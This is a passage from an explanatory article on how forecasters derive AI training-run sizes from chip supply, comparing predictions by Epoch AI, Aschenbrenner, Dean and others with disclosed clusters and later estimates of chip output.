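# Disclosed AI training clusters compared with the sizes that chip-supply forecasts predicted

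## How does a forecast get from chip shipments to a training run?

An AI company produces a large model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform on numbers with a decimal point. One such operation is a FLOP, and 3e26 FLOP means a 3 followed by 26 zeros. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so outsiders want to know how large the next runs will be, but developers seldom say. Forecasters therefore start from the supply of chips, which limits how large a run can be. A few companies make almost all AI chips, and analysts estimate how many leave the factories. Forecasters then use a series of multiplications to convert that number into the FLOP of one company's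 largest run.

A training run can use a small fraction of the chips shipped in the same year. According to a 2023 Financial Times report relayed by Business Insider, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, hoped to ship between 1.5 and 2 million of its leading chip, the H100, in 2024, up from a target of 500,000 for 2023. The largest run of 2024 for which a developer openly documented the hardware was Meta's run for the language model Llama 3.1 405B. It used up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), or roughly 1% of the expected shipments. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on computing in AI, calculated in 2024 that 2 million H100s would be enough for a run of 6e27 FLOP, about 160 times the 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta's run used.

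The gap does not prove a miscalculation. Epoch AI was estimating what one laboratory could do with a large part of a full year's output, whereas Meta released its model in July 2024, so no chip from the second half of that year could have been used to train it. Finding where the other 99% of the chips went requires examining each factor in the multiplication separately.

### The chain

Written as one line, the calculation is:

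chips produced × company share × run share × peak speed per chip × seconds of training × utilisation = FLOP of the run

Each multiplication is a conversion step, and different people hold the true value for each factor.

- Chips produced is the number of AI chips that exist and could work on the run. Chip makers know it, and everyone else relies on estimates.
- Company share is the fraction of the world's AI chips that one company can use. The company knows its own chip count, but it has to guess at its rivals' and therefore at the fraction.
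- Run share is the fraction of a company's chips that works on its largest single run. The company's own engineers know it. The remaining chips answer customers' queries, run experiments or do work unrelated to large models.
- Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Manufacturers print it on data sheets, though it depends on how many binary digits the chip keeps for each number: an H100 reaches about 1e15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 with 8-bit numbers.
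- Seconds of training is the length of the run. Only the developer knows it exactly.
- Utilisation is the FLOP the run performs divided by the FLOP its chips could perform at peak speed in the same time. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so the value always falls well short of 100%. Here too the developer has the figure; Meta's Llama team measured 38 to 43% in normal operation.

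Forecasters estimate the first two factors differently. Epoch AI's 6e27 rests on the H100s expected in 2024 alone, although a company can also use chips it acquired in earlier years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from the stock of all AI chips in the world, which it put at the equivalent of 10 million H100s in early 2025. Neither choice is wrong, but a company's share of the stock may differ from its share of one year's shipments, because new buyers enter the market and existing buyers change how fast they buy.

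The words "can use" in the definition of company share also matter, because many AI developers rent chips. OpenAI trains on chips that Microsoft owns, and Anthropic trains on chips that Amazon owns. Dean has one table for owners and another for end-users, and the end-user table lists OpenAI with about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2024. A table based only on chip purchases would list OpenAI with almost none.

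### A worked example

Suppose Nvidia ships 1 million H100s, one company gets 20% of them, and it uses half of those for a single 100-day training run at 35% utilisation. These are round numbers for illustration and don't come from any forecast.

| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 chips |
| Company share | 20% | 200,000 chips |
| Run share | 50% | 100,000 chips |
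| Peak speed per chip | 1e15 FLOP per second | 1e20 FLOP per second |
| Seconds of training | 8.64 million (100 days) | 8.6e26 FLOP |
| Utilisation | 35% | 3.0e26 FLOP |

Doubling any one factor doubles the answer. The result is 6e26 FLOP if the company either gets 40% of the chips instead of 20% or trains for 200 days instead of 100.

A forecast's error ratio is the predicted value divided by the realised value. A ratio of 1 is exact, and a ratio above 1 is an overestimate. If a forecaster predicted the 3e26 in the example and the company then performed 1.5e26, the ratio is 2. Each factor in the forecast also has an error ratio, and because the forecast multiplies the factors together, its error ratio is the product of theirs.

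Because the forecast multiplies six factors, small errors in the same direction compound. A forecaster who sets every factor 20% too high will predict a run about three times too large. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a forecast that sets the company share at twice its true value and the run share at half will still get the final figure right if the other factors are correct. Checking only the final figure is therefore a weak test.

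By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI's 6e27 is about 160 times Meta's 3.8e25 mostly because Epoch AI assumed more chips. It gave one laboratory a quarter of 2 million H100s, about 30 times as many chips as Meta used. It also counted them at their 8-bit speed, while Meta trained at 16 bits, which accounts for a factor of 2. It allowed six months of training against Meta's 72 days, which accounts for a factor of 2.5. Utilisation was about 40% in both, so the other three factors together give roughly the full difference.

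The "quarter" in that calculation combines two factors. Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied company, which it took to be Google, held about 33% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2024, and that such a company could use 80% of its chips for training. Multiplying the two gives 26%. Comparing this forecast with others requires separating the factors, because another forecaster's 25% may be the company share alone.

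### Fleet, site, cluster and run

A company's fleet is all the AI chips it owns or rents, wherever they are. A site is one data-centre building or campus, which may hold several clusters and serve several users. A cluster is a group of chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. A training run is the final computation that produces one model, excluding the experiments before it.

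Meta had a different number for nearly every one of these in 2024. Its announced target for the end of the year was a fleet equal to 600,000 H100 GPUs. The cluster its Llama team describes had 24,000 GPUs, of which the run used no more than 16,000. A reader who took the 600,000 for the size of a training run would overestimate it by a factor of at least 37. In Meta's case, run share covers two reductions, from the fleet to one cluster and from that cluster to the part the run used.

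Company announcements add to the confusion by giving large chip counts without the details needed to interpret them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies attract investors' attention by publishing large figures and also benefit from leaving rivals unsure of their position. In 2023, for instance, Amazon's cloud business announced clusters of 20,000 H100s without stating whether the chips were on one campus. Chip names can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so a count of GB200s may mean that many GPUs or twice as many. Epoch AI's researchers found that a phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually refers to 50,000 B200 GPUs.

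Specialists define a cluster in different ways. Pilz and colleagues considered four definitions: chips in a single building, chips on a single campus, chips within a fixed distance of each other, and any set of chips that can train a large model together. The last is closest to what a forecaster wants, but testing it requires details of network design that companies almost never publish, so Pilz and colleagues chose the contiguous campus. Epoch AI's database of data centres groups buildings more loosely, combining those that share an operator and lie, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. Epoch AI warns that these buildings "may or may not be networked together". An entry therefore gives an upper limit on the size of the cluster at that site, but is not evidence that a cluster of that size exists.

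A training run occasionally uses more chips than any single site holds. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model on chips spread over several data centres, so a forecaster who caps a run at the size of the largest known campus can also guess too low.

### Counting unlike chips, and counting by power

Google designs its own chips (TPUs), Amazon has a line called Trainium, and Nvidia replaces its models about every two years. To add up these different chips, forecasters convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Nvidia's B200 counts as two and a half H100s because it performs about 2.5e15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, compared with about 1e15 for the H100.

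The answer depends on the number format. Epoch AI took a planned Amazon cluster of up to 100,000 Trainium2 chips, with a peak of 6.5e19 FLOP per second, and found that it equals about 66,000 H100s at the H100's 16-bit speed but only 33,000 at its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's 2024 study counts H100-equivalents at 16 bits, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database counts them at 8 bits. Whoever takes a chip count from one source has to multiply it by the matching speed, or the result will be wrong by a factor of 2 before any forecasting has begun. (The unit can mislead in subtler ways too, since two chips with the same peak speed may not train a model equally fast.)

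A site's chip count can also be estimated from its power, because companies often describe new sites in megawatts or gigawatts. IT power is what the computing hardware needs: chips, the servers around them and the network. Facility power is IT power plus cooling and electrical losses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that the surrounding equipment raises this to nearly 1,400 watts of IT power per chip, and that cooling and losses bring the total to about 1,700 watts of facility power. A gigawatt of facility power therefore supports about 590,000 H100s. Mistaking it for IT power would raise the estimate to about 730,000. The size of this error depends on the site. Epoch AI assumes that facility power exceeds IT power by 20% at the largest cloud companies and by 40% elsewhere.

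Both figures describe capacity. The data centres Epoch AI tracks typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. This percentage differs from chip utilisation because a chip waiting for data still consumes electricity. A site can therefore draw most of its power capacity while its chips perform well under half of their peak FLOP.

### What outsiders can see

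Outsiders estimate chip production from leaks and from Nvidia's revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* attributes the target of 1.5 to 2 million H100s to unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. For H100s that Nvidia had already shipped by the start of 2024, Epoch AI started from the 650,000 that the analyst firm Omdia had counted at major buyers, then divided Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue by $30,000 per chip to get an upper limit of 1.6 million. A year later, Pilz and colleagues could place the total of H100s and the closely related H200s only between 2.5 and 4.5 million. The number of chips that already exist is the best-documented number in the chain, and it is uncertain by almost a factor of 2.

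Forecasts estimate each company's share of the chips from similar material and the companies' own statements. Omdia estimated that Meta had acquired 150,000 H100s by the end of 2023, and Meta had said it would hold the equivalent of 600,000 by the end of 2024. Epoch AI could therefore say only that Meta's stock at the start of 2024 was between the two figures.

Sites are easier to track, since a data centre is hard to hide. Analysts at Epoch AI buy satellite images, count the cooling units and their fans, and convert the cooling capacity into IT power. They compare the result with permits for backup generators and with the operator's publications. By their own assessment, their estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, in Abilene, Texas, their six sources put the facility power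 of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts. The method can fail badly. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model returned 1.5 gigawatts, and they caught the error because that was far too much for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues against relying on permits and company publications alone, because permits go out of date when plans change.

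Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha* puts that Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power, and lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Satellite images cannot show who uses the site, what share of it they have, or whether they train models there or serve them to customers.

The main source on a training run itself is the developer's technical paper, if there is one. Meta published the number of chips, the FLOP and the utilisation for Llama 3, so almost every check of this kind includes it. Most developers publish none of these figures. Pilz and colleagues looked for the cluster behind each of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. They found a plausible cluster for about half, but none for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they found official confirmation for only a third.

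Run share is the hardest factor to observe because it requires figures for a company's chip fleet and one of its training runs at the same date, so forecasters have mostly had to infer it. Epoch AI's 80% follows from a rule of thumb that developers use about as much computing power to run models as to train them while training grows fourfold a year. It also assumes that all the training chips go to one run. Dean estimates 40% for a leading company, averaged over a period of months and covering several kinds of training. He calls his forecasts of chip production and company shares informed, but labels the section containing the 40% a best guess.

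## What did the supply-based forecasts predict?

A forecaster can start with the chip supply and calculate the largest training run it could support. They can also start with a run, usually the next one on a growth trend, calculate how many chips it would need, and check whether factories make that many.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started with the training run and estimated how long chip supply could keep up with the exponential growth in the computing power behind the largest models, which OpenAI researchers had highlighted in 2018. They calculated that by the end of 2025, training one model on this trend would take every GPU (the most common kind of AI chip) in every data centre for three years, the conventional lifespan of such a chip. The developer would have to start at the end of 2022 and use every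 accelerator made since 2019. In terms of the chain, company share and run share are both 100%. Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to train a model this way. They used the result to argue that growth had to slow, so the calculation does not predict a cluster size that later disclosures could confirm or refute.

The H100 shortage of 2023 produced more specific numbers. That August, the blog post *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023) circulated widely among AI developers, and VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley* relayed a set of guesses about how many H100s each company wanted: 50,000 for OpenAI, 22,000 for the start-up Inflection, "maybe 25k" for Meta and 30,000 for each of the big cloud companies. These were orders that companies hoped to place, and they were not tied to a date or a training run. The guess for Meta was far below its actual purchases, which the analyst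 firm Omdia later estimated at 150,000 by the end of the year. It is close to the size of the 24,000-chip cluster that Meta's Llama team later described, but only by coincidence.

### Extending a trend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. One chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, gives a size for the largest training cluster in every second year up to 2030.

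Aschenbrenner began with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. Outside analysts put its cluster at about 25,000 A100s. The A100, the H100's predecessor, is a third to half as fast, so he rounded the cluster to 10,000 H100-equivalents. He had estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or 10 every two years. At that rate, clusters would reach 100,000 H100-equivalents around 2024, 1 million around 2026, 10 million around 2028 and 100 million around 2030. He allowed 1 kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent, so these clusters would need 100 megawatts, 1 gigawatt, 10 gigawatts and 100 gigawatts.

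This calculation does not use chip production. He applied a growth trend in FLOP per run to the number of chips, which is valid only if runs stay the same length and chips stay equally well used. Epoch AI found that training runs of notable models had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. If that continued, clusters would need to grow only 2.6-fold a year to deliver the same growth in FLOP, and the 2026 cluster would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1 million.

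The power figures are less precise than the chip figures. Aschenbrenner cited an estimate of 1,400 watts for an H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment, but used 1 kilowatt as a round number. At 1,400 watts each, 100,000 H100s need 140 megawatts, and 100 megawatts is enough for only about 71,000. A cluster could therefore match his 2024 figure for either chips or power and miss the other. He called the whole table "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations".

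He considered whether chip supply would limit cluster size. He estimated that factories would make AI chips equivalent to 5 to 10 million H100s in 2024. That included about 5 million data-centre GPUs from Nvidia, a minority of them a newer model that counts as at least two H100s, plus chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others. He noted that one year's chips would almost be enough for the cluster he expected in 2028, "if they were all diverted to one cluster". He concluded that electricity would limit cluster size before chips did.

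Dividing his cluster sizes by his production estimates shows that he expected the largest cluster to hold 1 to 2% of a year's output in 2024 and about 10% in 2028, when it would have 10 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents produced. He expected the share to rise because a few leading laboratories would replace the many companies then building large clusters. But he also expected most GPUs to serve customers, and he cited Meta, which by his account had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. At that ratio, a company would need 78 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to have 10 million in one cluster. For his 2028 figure to hold, the leading company would have to concentrate its chips far more than Meta did or own a very large part of the world's chips.

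In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues also extended a trend, using their data on existing machines. They projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, far less than Aschenbrenner's 100 gigawatts. The estimates differ partly because Aschenbrenner kept power per H100-equivalent constant for eight years, although each new generation of chips performs more FLOP per watt. Supply would easily cover 2 million chips, since factories would make nearly 10 million chips of that size in 2030 even if output grew by only 30% a year from 2 million H100s in 2024.

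### A ceiling on the largest run

That 30% comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's researchers examined whether limits on electricity, chips or training data, or delays when many chips exchange results, would stop that growth before the end of the decade. They concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity to run short first and chips second.

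Epoch AI based its estimate of chip output on two manufacturing steps that were already limiting Nvidia: advanced packaging, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins a processor to its memory, and the production of that memory. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024 and had announced growth of 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix, a leading memory maker, expected demand to grow by 60% a year. TSMC also forecast 50% annual growth in demand for AI servers, but this implied only about 35% more chips a year because Epoch AI assumed that part of the growth would come from higher prices. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that chip output would grow by 30 to 100% a year. It gave this range, like all its others, an 80% chance of containing the true value. Starting from 2 million H100s in 2024, that growth gives 2.6 to 4 million chips of the same size in 2025 and 3.4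 to 8 million in 2026.

Epoch AI estimated that the H100s expected in 2024 would be enough for a training run of 6e27 FLOP. This figure already assumes that one laboratory gets only about a quarter of the chips. Multiplying it by a 20% company share and the 80% that Epoch AI assigns to training gives about 1e27 FLOP, which is too low because it applies the company's share twice.

The correct calculation starts from the number of chips. A fifth of 2024's 2 million H100s is 400,000, and 80% of that is 320,000. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, these chips perform 4e27 FLOP. Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit precision halves the total to 2e27, and running for three months instead of six halves it again to 1e27. So 1e27 FLOP is a fair estimate of what a company with a fifth of 2024's H100s could have done in a three-month, 16-bit run, although the careless method gives the same number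 only by coincidence.

Anyone who wants to test the company share has to decide which one, because Epoch AI used several. It estimated that a single laboratory owned between 10 and 40% of data-centre GPUs at any time. When it worked out how many chips the world must make in 2030 for a 2e29 run to be possible, it supposed that one laboratory could get at most about 20% of production. Its 33% for Google came with a range of 20 to 50%. (The 10 to 40% range reappeared in January 2025 in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), as the estimate of one study. This is the same evidence, so it adds no support.)

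The study also uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents for two different quantities. One is the world output that a 2e29 FLOP run would require if a single laboratory received a fifth of that output. The other is Epoch AI's median projection of how many chips one laboratory could devote to training in 2030, which would be enough for 9e29 FLOP.

The 80% applies when a large run begins. Epoch AI argued that companies could put most of their new capacity into training first and use it to serve customers later. It acknowledged that some might reserve a substantial part for customers from the start. The rule of thumb behind the 80% leaves no chips for experiments or generating training data.

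Epoch AI did not expect any company to reach the ceiling soon. It estimated that the largest runs to date had used about 5e25 FLOP. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, a run of 6e27 FLOP would arrive around the start of 2028. Epoch AI called the question of whether companies would spend tens of billions of dollars or more on a run "ultimately outside the scope of this article".

### From the world's chips to a dated run

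*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AI systems. Dean supplied its computing figures and modeled the leading company on OpenAI. He worked forward from the world's stock of chips to training runs with FLOP counts and start and end dates.

He estimated that the stock rose from 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 8.5 million a year later, and predicted 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. This growth of about 2.25 times a year combines a 1.35-fold annual increase in computing power per unit of chip area with a 1.65-fold annual increase in the chip area produced. To get the second figure, he assumed that packaging and memory capacity would double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The resulting 65%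 annual growth in chip area is within Epoch AI's range of 30 to 100%.

Dean estimated how many of the 2025 chips each buyer would get, starting from announced spending. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for the year. He assumed that 70% would go to AI servers, up from 55% the year before, and that an H100-equivalent would cost about $23,000, which gives 2.4 million H100-equivalents. The same method gave 2.2 million each for Amazon and Google, 1.6 million for Meta and 1.3 million for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These total 9.7 million, or 88% of the 11 million that he expected factories to make that year. That leaves 1.3 million for China, the smaller American cloud companies and everyone else, a group that he estimated held more than a third of the world's stock at the end of 2024. Unless this group's share fell very quickly, either his estimate of the five companies' purchases was too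 high or his estimate of production was too low.

Dean expected the leading developer's share to rise. From reports about OpenAI's costs he inferred that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024 and 460,000 by the end of the year, about 5% of the world total. He assumed 6% for the period of his first run and 9% for that of his second, and expected the largest two or three developers to hold 15 to 20% each by the end of 2027. Dean named the first two models Agent-0 and Agent-1. Their arithmetic is as follows, with the intermediate results worked out from his inputs:

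| | Agent-0 | Agent-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | October 2024 to May 2025 | July 2025 to February 2026 |
| World stock of chips (H100-equivalents) | 10 million | 18 million |
| Leading company's share | 6% | 9% |
| Chips it can use | 600,000 | 1.62 million |
| Part used for training | 40% | 40% |
| Chips used for training | 240,000 | 648,000 |
| FLOP in eight months at peak speed (16-bit) | 5.0e27 | 1.4e28 |
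| Dean's published figure | 1e27 | 4e27 |
| Utilisation this implies | 20% | 29% |

The Agent-1 figure agrees with the 30% utilisation that Dean used elsewhere for the leading company's computing budget, but 30% would give 1.5e27 for Agent-0 rather than 1e27. Dean assumed 35% for pre-training (the long initial phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text) and only 20% for the post-training that follows. A mixture of the two gives about 1.4e27, which rounds to 1e27 at the one-digit precision he used. For testing the forecast, 1e27 is therefore best treated as anything from about 1e27 to 1.5e27.

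Dean's figures also cover more than what people usually call a training run. He estimated that half of the training computation in 2025 would go to pre-training and half to post-training, so a disclosed pre-training run is comparable with only about half of his total. For 2024 he described a single OpenAI pre-training run of about 3e26 FLOP, on 100,000 H100s for four months. He believed that OpenAI's largest well-connected cluster was about that size. The 240,000 chips behind Agent-0 would not fit in it, so they are better read as an average across several training jobs.

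Dean's 40% is lower than Epoch AI's 80% partly because he allowed for work that Epoch AI left out. In his 2025 breakdown, 30% of the leading company's computing power serves customers, 20% generates training data, and 10% goes to experiments, automated research and monitoring.

The forecasts differ more on company shares. Dean's Agent-0 uses 2.4% of the world's chips (6% times 40%), whereas Epoch AI allowed a single run 26%. The choice of company accounts for most of this gap. Epoch AI chose the largest owner, Google, and counted all of Google's own chips. Dean estimated that Google had 21% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2024, but thought that only about 30% of Google's fleet worked on advanced AI. He believed that most of the rest ran recommendation systems. By his estimates, Google had about 6% of the world's AI computing power available for advanced AI, hardly more than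 OpenAI.

### What makes a fair test

These forecasts imply very different numbers of chips working on the largest model in late 2024. Aschenbrenner's figure is 100,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster, Dean's is an average of 240,000 in training, and Epoch AI's is a maximum of 500,000. The three figures can't all be scored the same way.

Epoch AI's 6e27 FLOP is a ceiling, so only a larger run could refute it, and Meta's run of 3.8e25 FLOP does not. Fleet sizes and disclosed runs can more directly test two estimates used to calculate the ceiling: that Google held about a third of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024, and that a company can put 80% of its chips into one run. The second is slightly harder to test because Epoch AI wrote "perhaps by as much as 80%", which is closer to an upper limit than to an average. Aschenbrenner and Dean predicted actual sizes rather than upper limits,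 so a cluster or run much smaller than they expected counts against them.

A forecast made before the event is better evidence than the same method applied afterwards, because someone who knows the answer can choose inputs that lead to it. Epoch AI's method gives 5e26 FLOP with 1.5 million H100s, 16% of them in one run, 16-bit numbers and two months of training. It gives 1.5e28 FLOP with 2 million H100s, 40% of them in one run, 8-bit numbers and nine months of training. All these inputs come from the same study, but the results differ by a factor of 30. An analyst in 2026 could therefore choose reasonable inputs that "predict" almost any large run of 2024.

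The forecasts also had very different lead times. Aschenbrenner published his figure for 2024 in June of that year, when companies had already ordered most of the hardware, so his figure of 1 million for 2026 is a much stronger test. Dean published in April 2025, six months into the eight months he assigned to Agent-0, so his 1e27 figure is largely an estimate of a training run that was already under way but that its developer had not disclosed. Agent-1 was still entirely in the future, although the spending plans that would pay for its chips were public.

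Aschenbrenner's forecast cluster sizes grow 3.2-fold a year, so if a cluster arrives a year late, his forecast looks 3.2 times too high. Any error ratio for his clusters therefore has to include the month used for the comparison. August is the natural choice because he counted from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022. The comparison also has to use cluster sizes. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* puts the largest single site at about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026, but a site is not always one cluster.

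The number format also affects each company's share of total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* now calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit performance, unlike the 2024 study, so a company that owns many chips of another design can have a different share under the two definitions for the same set of chips.

The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI thanked both Dean and Konstantin Pilz in its 2024 study, and Dean thanked Pilz in his. Dean also compared his estimates of what each company owned with Epoch AI's ranges and was reassured that they matched. But he misread Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon. He gave Amazon the same range as Google, 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, when Epoch AI had said only that Amazon was unlikely to have more than Google.

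The checkable predictions are these, with the date of publication and the period each one applies to:

| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Value | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Chips needed by one run on the old trend | Every data-centre GPU for three years | End of 2025 |
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Largest training cluster | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW | 2024 |
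| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Largest training cluster | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | 2026 |
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | World output of AI chips | 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents | 2024 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Largest run that the year's H100s could support (ceiling) | 6e27 FLOP | 2024 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | One company's share of the world's AI chips | 10 to 40%; 33% for the largest | Start of 2024 |
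| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Part of a company's chips available for its largest run | 80% | Up to 2030 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Length of a run | 2 to 9 months | Up to 2030 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Growth in chip output | 30 to 100% a year | Up to 2030 |
| Pilz and colleagues | April 2025 | Leading AI supercomputer | 2 million chips, 9 GW | 2030 |
| Dean | April 2025 | World stock of AI chips | 18 million, 40 million and 100 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025, 2026 and 2027 |
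| Dean | April 2025 | Leading company's share of that stock | 6%, then 9% | October 2024 to May 2025, then July 2025 to February 2026 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Part of its computing power used for training | 40% | 2024 to 2026 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Leading company's training computation (partly in the past) | 1e27 FLOP | October 2024 to May 2025 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Leading company's training computation | 4e27 FLOP | July 2025 to February 2026 |

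## Were chip production and its division between companies forecast correctly?

Dean's figures for chip production are the easiest to check, because he gave one for every year. He put output in 2024 at 5 million H100-equivalents and expected 11 million in 2025 and 25 million in 2026. Epoch AI has since estimated quarterly sales of each leading AI chip from company revenue and analysts' reports. Its estimates for 2024 add up to 5.3 million H100-equivalents, so Dean's figure was only 6% too low. But he published in April 2025, so only his figures for 2025 and 2026 were forecasts, and they were too low by a larger margin.

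### The bottleneck

Dean and Epoch AI both expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit output, and neither expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC prints processors. TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

There were plenty of wafers for AI chips. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that 2 million H100s would use about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that class of processor. Nvidia could also have bought more, since its high profit margins let it outbid the phone makers that bought most of the rest. Dean estimated that AI chips had used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced types of production line in 2023. Even if AI chip output doubled every year, he expected it to need no more than about 40% by 2027.

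Packaging had little spare capacity because AI chips already filled most of the lines, and each new line needed complex equipment from many suppliers and trained staff. TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023, and analysts expected 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024. Memory makers had sold nearly all the HBM they could produce until 2026, and much of the growth in HBM output came from converting ordinary memory lines.

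The forecasters identified the right bottleneck. Epoch AI concluded in its *Data Insights* series in March 2026 that packaging and HBM, not the supply of processors, had held back production in 2025. But the forecasters underestimated how fast manufacturers would expand packaging and HBM capacity.

### Output in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's sales data for 2025 are complete only through September, so the full-year total has to come from another source. Manufacturers had sold 9.7 million H100-equivalents that year by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Subtracting the 6.9 million sold by the end of 2024 leaves about 13 million for 2025. According to the same article, the capacity added each year grew 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, which gives about 14 million. Dean's forecast of 11 million was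 therefore about 20% too low.

The best available figure for 2026 is a projection. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for late October 2026 estimated that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held for the whole year, manufacturers would sell 33 to 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Dean's forecast of 25 million. He would be right only if output had less than doubled, which is possible. Epoch AI saw some evidence of slower growth, though it was not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July.

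| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output in 2024 (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) | 5 to 10 million | 5.3 million | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Nvidia H100s shipped in 2024 (Epoch AI, August 2024) | 2 million | 2.7 million, including H200s | 0.75 |
| World output in 2024 (Dean, after the event) | 5 million | 5.3 million | 0.94 |
| World output in 2025 (Dean) | 11 million | 13 to 14 million | 0.8 |
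| World output in 2026 (Dean) | 25 million | 33 to 35 million, projected | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| World stock at the end of 2024 (Dean) | 8.5 million | 6.9 million | 1.2 |
| World stock at the end of 2025 (Dean) | 18 million | 20 million | 0.9 |

All the world figures are in H100-equivalents. Dean calculates these by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds. The two methods give nearly the same ratio to an H100 for most chips, so the difference hardly matters here.

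The shortfall in the H100 count affects Epoch AI's ceiling for 2024. With the 2.7 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia actually sold instead of the expected 2 million H100s, and everything else unchanged, the ceiling rises from 6e27 to 8e27 FLOP. (The H200 is an H100 with better memory and the same peak speed.)

Dean's forecast of the chip stock at the end of 2025 is closer to later estimates than his forecast of the year's output, because two errors partly cancelled. His stock at the start of the year was 1.6 million H100-equivalents too high, but he had it growing by only 9.5 million, about 3.6 million less than the later estimates imply. Some of the initial excess may be real chips, since his count included older ones and Epoch AI's begins in 2022.

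### Growth in the number and speed of chips

Comparing growth rates makes Dean's error look larger than it was. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), while Dean expected 2.25-fold growth. But Epoch AI fitted its rate to the chips sold each quarter, while Dean's rate describes the total stock of chips. His production figures grow 2.2-fold from 2024 to 2025 and 2.3-fold the following year.

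The fitted growth rate of 3.3-fold a year also includes the boom of 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024, which raises the fitted rate a little more. Epoch AI considers this effect minimal because, it says, these companies made less than 10% of the world's output in the first quarter of 2024, but their share is 25% in its own data for that quarter. Since 2024 the rate has been 2.5-fold a year, and by that measure the output growth Dean forecast was too low by about 10% a year.

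Dean had forecast that the total silicon area of chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year and computing power per unit of area 1.35-fold. Epoch AI counts chips rather than area. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, the number of chips sold rose from 6.0 to 7.7 million, a factor of 1.3, while the computing power of the average chip rose from 0.57 to 1.26 H100-equivalents, a factor of 2.2. At first sight, Dean was wrong to expect quantity to grow faster than performance.

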